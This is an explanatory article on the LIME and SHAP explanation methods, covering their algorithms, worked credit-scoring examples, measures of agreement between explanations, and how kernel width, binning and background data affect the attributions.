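# LIME and SHAP: how they explain predictions, and how well the explanations hold across models and datasets

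## What do LIME and SHAP explain, and when does an explanation generalise?

LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a bank model's estimate that a loan applicant will probably default, for example, each method scores every piece of information about the applicant by how far it pushed the estimate up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), showed that LIME and five other methods share a common form, and derived SHAP's scores from a rule in game theory. Whether such scores can be treated as facts about the model depends on how well they hold up across repeated runs, retrained models and other data.

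### Models, predictions and explanations

A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. For example, a bank may have records of old loans that show each borrower's existing debt, income, length of credit history and loan amount, and whether the borrower defaulted. The first four are the *features*. Training adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The model then turns a new applicant's features into a *prediction*, in this case a probability of default. Suppose the average applicant gets 0.20, one applicant gets 0.70, and the bank refuses her.

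If the model were a short weighted sum, its weights would show the reason for a prediction. Many banks use models that are harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, reports that the most common type was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and made up 32% of reported uses. Such a model has no single weight for income, so LIME and SHAP supply a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces after training. An *attribution* is the score that this account gives to one feature for one prediction. For the refused applicant, SHAP might return attributions of 0.21 for debt, 0.20 for income, 0.05 for credit history and 0.04 for the loan amount. These add up to 0.50, the difference between her prediction and the average prediction. SHAP requires its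 attributions to add up in this way, but LIME does not.

Both methods are *local*: they explain one prediction. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour overall, for instance that debt matters most across all applicants. The loan amount may rarely affect the estimate overall but determine it for someone who asks for ten times the usual sum. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that global explanations mainly concern developers, validators and regulators, while individual customers want local ones. People also use local explanations to build global ones. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves proposed judging the whole model by reading the explanations for a small set of representative predictions. This works only if the explanations hold beyond the cases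 they came from, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list an inability to generalise to a broader population as a known limitation of explanation techniques.

LIME and the general form of SHAP are also *model-agnostic*. They only need to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the model is a set of trees or a neural network. LIME feeds the model many altered copies of the applicant's record and fits a simple model, the *surrogate*, to the results. SHAP compares the outputs when different subsets of features count as present.

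LIME and SHAP can run on any model, but they return a list of scores whether or not the explanation is reliable. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. Its usual surrogate is linear, so if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no linear surrogate that matches it there, and the explanation lacks *local fidelity*. LIME also can't express some kinds of behaviour, such as a model classifying sepia-toned photographs as retro. It explains images by the presence or absence of patches, which can't represent the tone of the whole picture. An exact SHAP calculation covers every subset of features, which means 16 subsets for four features and over a billion for thirty, so general-purpose implementations work from a sample.

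### Who relies on the scores

Finance offers some of the clearest evidence of use. Among firms already using AI in the Bank of England survey, 81% used some explainability method, and SHAP, at 64%, was the second most popular after general rankings of feature importance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that AI use has since risen from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86% of the 196 respondents to the survey's 2026 edition, though the pool of respondents changed. Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could use complex models if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and take account of those tools' limitations. In the guidance's example, a customer is told that driving history had a 40% impact on their premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. But Bauer, Franke and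 colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* that current rules do not settle what counts as a sufficient explanation or how anyone can verify its fidelity, while the techniques permit "multiple plausible narratives". This makes repeatability important, because if a second run gives different reasons, the customer cannot tell what to change and a lender could keep whichever list it prefers.

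In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of two SHAP runs that explain the same prediction differently. A neural network trained on German credit data rejects, with high confidence, a loan application from someone they call Alice. One SHAP run ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan as the top three features. Another run, on the same model and application with the same prediction, ranks three different features at the top: her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

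### What it means for an explanation to generalise

In Alice's case, the explanation fails a minimal test because it changes on a rerun. Nothing about the decision has changed, so the difference must come from the method's own random sampling. LIME randomly samples altered copies of the original and gives closer copies more weight. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of this weighting, but weighting only limits the influence of distant copies, and the nearby ones are still drawn at random.

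Explanations are harder to judge when the input changes slightly. If Alice earned £30,100 instead of £30,000 and her prediction barely moved, she would expect much the same explanation, but the Financial Stability Institute paper warns that small changes in the data can produce drastically different ones. Some of that change may be legitimate, because a model built from decision trees can have a real threshold between the two incomes. Reruns and small input changes both test an explanation's *stability*, which is how little it changes when something that should not matter changes.

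Explanations can also differ because the model changes. Training usually involves chance, so a bank that retrains can end up with several models that predict about equally well. Statisticians call the collection of such models the *Rashomon set*. Two models in the set may rely on different features, so two different explanations can both be accurate. Alice can still object that her reasons depend on which model the bank happened to keep, but SHAP is not at fault. To separate the effects of the model and the explainer, Hwang and colleagues vary the random seed used in training while holding the explainer's settings fixed, then vary the explainer's sampling while holding the trained model fixed. They treat disagreement between explanation methods separately.

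Individual feature scores cannot carry over to a different dataset or type of model. For example, a score for credit history cannot apply to hospital records, which don't contain that feature. A finding about the method may or may not carry over. If SHAP's top three features stay the same when it is rerun for a decision tree on one credit dataset, that doesn't show that its results would be equally stable for a neural network on patient data.

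The last requirement is that a method keeps working as data grows and changes over time. A method that works well with four features may have to handle thousands, a sequence of readings in which order matters, or a population of borrowers that has shifted since the bank trained its model.

### Measuring agreement between two explanations

All of these comparisons need a measure of how far two explanations agree, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Here are three possible explanations of the earlier refusal, each adding up to 0.50.

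| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Credit history | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Loan amount | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The *distance between score vectors* (Euclidean or ℓ2 distance) is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. Every score differs by 0.01 between A and B, so the distance is √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02, which is small compared with scores of 0.2. But the main reason for the refusal is a different feature in A than in B.

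The other measures use only the features' ranking by absolute score. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. A and B have a top-1 overlap of 0 and a top-3 overlap of 2/3, since both top-3 lists contain debt and income, but one adds credit history and the other the loan amount. *Jaccard distance* divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, then subtracts the result from 1. For these top-3 lists, it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A distance of 0 means the lists contain the same features, and 1 means they have none in common, as with Alice. Neither measure depends on the order within the lists.

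*Rank correlation* compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n) for n features, where S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. A result of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. All four features move one place between A and B, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. A swap at the bottom lowers the correlation as much as a swap at the top, which suits few readers of explanations. *Rank-biased overlap* corrects for this by averaging the overlap of the top 1, the top 2 and so on down the list, with weights that favour the top. For A and B the overlaps are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1, and the result is 0.70 with Hwang and colleagues' weighting.

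| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between scores | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.70 | 1 |

Explanation C is nearly nine times as far from A as B is, but A and C agree perfectly on every rank measure. Whether distance or rank is the better measure depends on how people use the scores. A customer who receives an ordered list of reasons gets the same letter under A and C, and a different one under B. But an analyst who wants to know how much of the estimate debt accounts for would be badly misled by treating A and C as equivalent. Debt and income are almost tied in both A and B, though a ranked list hides this. One can fairly argue that these two explanations disagree very little, and that an honest report would call debt and income equally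 important.

In real data, too, two SHAP runs can produce similar scores but different top-three features. Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of runs on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrower records. The distance between scores almost never exceeded their threshold for notable disagreement, but the Jaccard distance between the top-three feature lists exceeded its own threshold in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on how they sampled the data. The two rates are not directly comparable because the thresholds come from different simulations, one that splits a fixed total at random among the features and one that randomly perturbs a shared ranking.

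The raw values are misleading without a comparison like this. With only four features, any two top-three lists must share at least two, so the overlap of 0.67 between A and B is the lowest possible. Rank-biased overlap, with the weighting above, cannot fall below 0.52 for four features even when one ranking reverses the other, so 0.70 indicates less agreement than it seems to. With sixteen features, two random top-three lists would share about a fifth of their entries on average. An overlap of 0.67 would then be a good result, and it would not be directly comparable with the 0.67 for four features.

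### Stability and correctness

A program that answered "debt, income, credit history, loan amount" to every request, without consulting the model, would get a perfect score on all of these measures of stability, even though its answers would usually be wrong.

An explanation is correct here if it agrees with the model, even if the model is a poor one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the classifier was relying on an accident of the data, so an explanation that highlighted religious words instead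 would have been wrong.

Making the scores more stable can move them away from a sensible reference. SHAP needs values for the features it treats as absent and takes them from *background data*, a set of examples. If each run draws a new random sample, the scores vary. An alternative is to summarise the data once by its cluster centres, using the k-means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. A user who compared only reruns would have chosen k-means and missed this difference. Hwang and colleagues don't call the k-means scores errors, because changing the background data slightly changes what the scores measure, and their reference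 is also a choice.

Despite its name, SHAP's *consistency axiom* does not guarantee that scores stay the same from run to run. Lundberg and Lee's axiom compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the first model as in the second, regardless of the other features, its score in the first must be at least as high. The axiom applies to exact scores, so SHAP can satisfy it in theory even when sampled estimates of those scores vary.

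If two SHAP runs return different scores for the same model, input and background data, at least one is inexact, because the exact scores are unique. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the scores are exact, and for most complex models there is no known correct answer to check them against. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.

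## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME's attributions are the coefficients of its surrogate model, which is usually a weighted sum. They depend on the model being explained, on how LIME alters the input, and on how much weight it gives to altered versions that are far from the original.

### The algorithm

LIME starts by splitting the input into components that can be present or absent. These often differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may turn words into long vectors of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but LIME's components for a text are its distinct words. For an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels (*superpixels*), and for a row of a table, they are the ranges in which its values lie. LIME marks each component 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so a list of ones represents the original input.

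Next, LIME switches off components at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how it does this for a text. LIME picks how many distinct words to remove, from one to all of them, and then picks which ones. If it picks "good", it removes every "good" in the text. A text with 20 distinct words loses about half of them on average, so the model scores many fragments that nobody would write. For images, LIME greys out the patches.

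The model then scores every version. For a classifier, the score is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a photograph that Google's Inception network scored 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The patches LIME picked out for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggested why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

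Finally, LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original, selects at most K components, and fits a linear model to the weighted versions.

### The objective and the kernel

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G

Here f is the model and G is a family of simple models, such as all linear ones. Each g in G is a candidate surrogate. The loss L measures how badly g matches f near x, πₓ determines what counts as near, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest total. For linear surrogates, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

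L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered versions. Each version has two forms: z is the text or image that the model receives, and z′ is the matching list of ones and zeros. The surrogate computes g(z′) = w · z′, which adds up the coefficients w of the components that are present. The software also fits a constant. The weight of each version comes from an exponential kernel:

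πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance, usually cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images, and σ is the *kernel width*. An unchanged input has a weight of 1, a version at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. A small σ restricts the fit to close versions, while a large σ lets distant versions count almost as much as close ones.

The penalty Ω limits the length of the explanation. It is zero if the surrogate uses at most K components and infinite if it uses more. Checking every possible set of K components would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution. They choose K components using Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. They then refit the coefficients by weighted least squares.

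### A worked example with two words

Suppose a text consists of two words, A and B. The model scores the full text at 0.9, A alone at 0.6, B alone at 0.3 and the empty text at 0.2. Give these versions illustrative weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With a constant c and coefficients a and b, LIME has to minimise

(0.9 − c − a − b)² + 0.5(0.6 − c − a)² + 0.5(0.3 − c − b)² + 0.1(0.2 − c)²

The solution is a = 0.56, b = 0.26 and c = 0.07. If all four versions have equal weights, the solution is a = 0.50, b = 0.20 and c = 0.15.

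| Version | Model | Weight | Weighted surrogate | Equal-weight surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Only the neighbourhood has changed between the two cases, not the model. A adds 0.6 to the score when B is present but 0.4 when B is absent, so no single number describes its effect. Equal weights give the average, 0.50. The unequal weights are larger for versions close to the full text, where B is present, so they move the estimate towards 0.6.

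The software reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Here it would be 0.98 with the unequal weights and 0.97 with equal ones. Both surrogates fit the model well, so R² isn't enough to choose between their answers.

In real texts, the width can reverse an attribution. In one text that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the software multiplies distances by 100. At this width, a version of a text that lacks half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths has a weight of 0.02. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

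LIME's explanation depends on how widely the samples are spread, as well as on their weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data in which a decision tree splits the cases into six groups, and three of eight features determine the label within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. With the usual spread, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the groups. When they cut the spread to a tenth for one case, LIME picked the three features that determine the label within that case's group. Both results are true of the data, but only the second is a local explanation, which is what LIME is meant to provide.

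### The version for tables

A bank explaining a refused loan would use LIME's version for tables. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), Ribeiro and colleagues originally proposed LIME for text and images, and the table version is part of the public software. The table version's default settings appear in LIME's documentation and in a public copy of the source file, *lime tabular*.

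By default, the software divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds about a quarter of the records. If the applicant's debt is in the top bin, the component for debt is present in altered records whose debt is also in that bin and absent in all others. For a feature with categories, such as type of housing, the component is present when the altered record has the same category as the applicant.

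The software then makes 5,000 records, the first of which is the original. For each feature, it picks a bin at random, weighted by the bin's frequency in the training data, and then draws a value within that bin from a truncated bell curve. It draws each feature separately, so it ignores any correlation between, say, income and loan amount. Ribeiro (2016) listed better sampling for tabular data among the improvements that contributors could make.

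The distance between a sample and the applicant is the square root of the number of features whose bins differ, so a debt just across a bin boundary is as far away as one at the far end of the range. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 1.5 for four features. The code takes the square root of the published kernel, which makes the weights fall more slowly with distance.

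| Features in a different bin | Weight with the published kernel | Weight in the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

A record that differs from the applicant's in every bin still has 41% of the weight of the original. The same is true with any number of features, because the width grows with the largest possible distance. So the default "neighbourhood" is the whole range of the training data, with somewhat more weight on similar records. In the R version, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*, the default width is instead the square root of the number of features, which is 2 in this case. Two analysts using the defaults in different software could therefore get different attributions for the same applicant.

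By default, the software also selects features differently from the 2016 paper. It sets K to 10 and uses Lasso only if the user asks for it. For K up to 6, it adds features one at a time. For larger K, it fits a model to all the features and keeps the K with the largest contributions. The final fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients slightly. With 5,000 samples the shrinkage is negligible, except when the kernel is so narrow that almost all the samples have weights close to zero.

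### What the coefficients measure

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed LIME on linear models, where the right explanation is obvious. They used a simplified version of LIME for tabular data that weights samples by their true distance from the input instead of by counting bins. They proved that with enough samples, each LIME coefficient settles near a fixed value proportional to the feature's slope in the model. A feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

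Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. LIME returned coefficients of about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the others. It found the right features and signs, but its coefficients for x₁ and x₂ differ greatly in size, while the model's slopes are equal in size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the values. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation, while x₁ kept a nonzero coefficient.

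The reason is that LIME compares samples inside the input's bin with samples outside it. If the slope is positive, samples below the bin have lower outputs and samples above it have higher ones. With a wide kernel, the weighted samples centre on the average of the data, and with a narrow one they centre on the input. If their centre falls exactly in the middle of the bin, the two sides cancel out, and being in the bin seems to make no difference. This happens when the kernel width ν satisfies

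ν² = s²(x − m)/(m − μ)

where x is the input's value, m is the midpoint of its bin, and μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation. The right-hand side must be positive, so the midpoint has to lie between the mean and the input. For a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, the third bin runs from 0 to 0.67. A feature with a value of 0.4 would vanish at a width of about 0.43, however steep its slope.

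This result does not hold for the software's default version. In their later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that for a linear model the default coefficient equals the slope times the difference between the feature's mean in the input's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. The coefficient does not depend on the kernel width, so changing the width cannot make it zero, but changing the number of bins can. For example, if a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1, then with four bins the input is in the bin from 0 to 5. That bin's mean is 2.5 and the other means average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the input is in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero for any slope. In an experiment with ten such features, moving from four bins to five brought all ten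 coefficients close to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the bins should not reduce a meaningful feature's coefficient to zero. The zero is partly defensible, since a value of 1 is close to the average and moves a linear model's output by only one times the slope. But by that measure, the four-bin coefficient overstates the effect more than threefold. Neither coefficient equals the slope, and a user who assumes it does will be misled. For feature values just below zero, the four-bin coefficient switches to −3.33 times the slope, although the model's output is still rising at the same rate.

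For models in general, the formula becomes simple when the kernel is wide. The coefficient for debt is then the model's average output for samples in the applicant's debt bin minus its average output for samples in the other bins. If these averages are 0.35 and 0.15, the coefficient is 0.20. This difference describes people with high debt across the training range more than it describes this applicant.

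All inputs in the same bins therefore also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two people who earn £30,000 and £30,100 will usually share a bin and an explanation. If a boundary runs between them, their explanations can be quite different even when the model's outputs for them are almost identical. The model's output usually varies within a bin but the surrogate's does not, so the surrogate can't match the model at every input there. Narrower bins reduce this problem, and users can also turn binning off.

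Kernel width still matters for non-linear models in the default version of LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a non-linear regression on wine data and found that a coefficient could change sign as the width varied, which they call worrying. They recommend wide kernels to avoid the range where signs flip, so they are content with the default width for tabular data. Wide kernels make the explanation steadier but less local, and the lack of locality was the problem in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

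Other results are reassuring. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so a random forest's explanation combines those of its trees. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the text version gives large coefficients to the words that determine a simple decision tree's prediction. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, a separate measure of how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But Garreau and von Luxburg found that binning can produce misleading artefacts when the table version explains a tree.

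### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues did not have this theory when they introduced LIME, so they relied on experiments. To check the explanations against a known answer, they trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten features per prediction. LIME's ten-feature explanations recovered more than 90% of the features the models used. The researchers used 15,000 samples per explanation and tuned LIME's settings, so the result may not hold for the defaults. The test also did not assess the sizes of the coefficients.

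Their best-known experiment concerned the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Removing the message headers didn't fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second classifier by deleting many such features by hand. To see which classifier had learned more about religion, they collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity.

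| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people choose the better of two classifiers when the worse one has higher test accuracy. They recruited people without machine-learning expertise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 for each version of the experiment. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. People chose well in every version. They did best with LIME explanations of documents that an algorithm had selected to cover many important words without repetition. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also helped, but less than LIME.

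In a follow-up, workers marked words to delete from the original classifier. Ten people did the first round, and their choices led to 250 retrained classifiers by the end of the third. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and each chain of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work.

These results show that LIME can expose a faulty model to people who know the subject. But this fault was easy to recognise because the word "Posting" has no obvious connection to atheism. If a loan model gives too much weight to income, the explanation will look reasonable, and the user would need accurate coefficients to notice the problem.

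In a similar experiment with images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was small.

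Because a linear surrogate can fail, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user, who could then switch to another kind of surrogate. The paper uses one fixed K, the number of features in an explanation, in each experiment, and leaves open how to choose K and how many samples LIME needs. LIME can also be slow. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes. Other researchers have since changed the interpretable components, the sampling and the surrogate, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graphs, survival models and health data recorded over time.

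## How does SHAP explain a prediction?

SHAP's attributions are *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1951 to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction and the model's output without any information about the input. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied Shapley values to individual predictions before SHAP appeared, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

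### Averaging over coalitions

Suppose a bank's model uses income (I), debt (D) and credit history (H), and puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.80. SHAP needs an output for every *coalition*, which is a subset of features that it treats as present while the others are absent. The rule that supplies these outputs is the *value function*, v. Here are its values for this applicant:

| Coalition | None | I | D | H | I, D | I, H | D, H | All |
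|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Income adds 0.10 to the prediction when no other feature is present, 0.15 when history is present, 0.20 when debt is present and 0.25 when both are. These are its *marginal contributions*, and none is more correct than the others as a measure of income's effect. Shapley's rule averages each feature's marginal contributions over every order in which the features could be added.

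| Order | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, H | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| I, H, D | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| D, I, H | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D, H, I | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| H, I, D | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| H, D, I | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.05 |

The attributions add up to 0.50, which is 0.80 − 0.30. The same average can be written without listing the orders. For M features, the attribution of feature i is

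φᵢ = Σ [s!(M − s − 1)!/M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For income, the sum is 0.10/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.25/3 = 0.175.

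SHAP splits the extra effect of a combination of features equally among them. Income alone adds 0.10 and debt alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.40, so each gets half of the extra 0.10. History adds nothing by itself, so its score of 0.05 comes entirely from its half of two small interactions, one with income and one with debt. Someone who sees only the three scores can't tell whether history works this way or raises the estimate by 0.05 in every case.

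### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the scores to add up to the prediction: f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, where φ₀ is the value of the empty coalition. *Missingness* gives a score of zero to any component that the original input lacks, such as a word that doesn't occur in the text. The *consistency axiom* compares two models with value functions v and v′. If

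v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every coalition S, then i's score under v′ must be at least as high as under v. Suppose a second loan model gives the same values, except that debt and history together add a further 0.10, so that D, H is worth 0.65 and all three features 0.90. History's score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and debt's from 0.275 to 0.325. A method that lowered either score would break the axiom.

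The theorem concerns *additive* attributions, where the surrogate adds up one number for each component present. LIME's linear surrogate has this form too. Lundberg and Lee state that only one additive attribution, the Shapley value, has all three properties. So if LIME's coefficients are not Shapley values, LIME must violate local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem as printed has a gap. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that crediting features in one fixed order also satisfies all three properties. In the loan example, the order I, D, H would give 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, which also add up to 0.50. A fourth property, *symmetry*, rules this out by requiring equal scores for two features that contribute equally to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had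 listed symmetry as an assumption, but the 2017 paper called it redundant. With symmetry included, the Shapley value is unique. The gap doesn't affect any score that SHAP computes.

A more practical limitation is that the scores are unique only for a given value function. Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes this function has been chosen, but there are several reasonable options, depending partly on which output is being explained. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that explaining the same model's probability, log odds or final decision can change the signs of the scores and which feature is most important. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 0.60, and v is 1 if a coalition's estimate exceeds 0.60 and 0 otherwise. Only the coalition of income and debt and the full coalition have a value of 1, so income and debt get 0.5 each and history gets 0,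 whereas debt was well ahead of income before. Both sets of scores are the unique Shapley values for their respective value functions.

The axioms also don't guarantee stability. Sampled estimates can vary between reruns. Retraining usually raises some of a feature's contributions and lowers others, and the consistency axiom doesn't apply in that case. New data can change the value function. Sarpong and Commey list stability under small input changes as a separate axiom, which requires the scores to change by less than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Local accuracy can make this impossible. If a tree model's output jumps from 0.30 to 0.80 at an income threshold, the scores of two applicants on either side must differ by 0.50 in total, however close their incomes are.

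Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match how people assign credit. They asked 52 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide a profit among three men, where the profit equaled the highest of the men's scores of 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Another 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, where both symptoms together gave 2 but either alone gave 5. The Shapley values are 1 and 1. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. But this is weak evidence about a model with thirty correlated features, because dividing a small profit among three men is the sort of problem Shapley had in mind.

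### Filling in absent features

Most models can't process an application with blanks in it. SHAP therefore replaces each absent feature with values from the background data and averages the outputs. To find the value of debt alone, for example, the software takes every background applicant, substitutes this applicant's debt, keeps the background applicant's own income and history, and runs the model. The value of the empty coalition is simply the model's average output on the background data. In the loan example, this is 0.30. (This is marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP makes the filled-in values depend on the present ones, which matters when features are correlated.)

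SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference record or a k-means summary for larger ones. The choice of background affects speed, but it also determines what the prediction is compared with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. The paper adds that there may be no real case with that output.

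*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses an invented example to show how much an attribution depends on the background data. A removals company's model gives every man a hiring score of 1 and every woman 0. The company's applicant pool is 90% men, so the average score is 0.90 and being male gets an attribution of 0.10. The attribution rises to 0.50 if half of the background applicants are men. The model discriminates completely in both cases, but someone who saw only the 0.10 could conclude that sex hardly affects the score.

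Merrick and Taly found a similar effect in a loan-default model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which was too high for approval under a rule that accepts 15% of applications. They explained the score by comparing the borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only.

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
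|---|---|---|
| Average score in the background | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

When the borrower is compared with all applicants, her debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income seem irrelevant, but most of those applicants were also refused. A borrower who asks why she was refused when others were approved needs the second column, where these three features account for about a third of the total.

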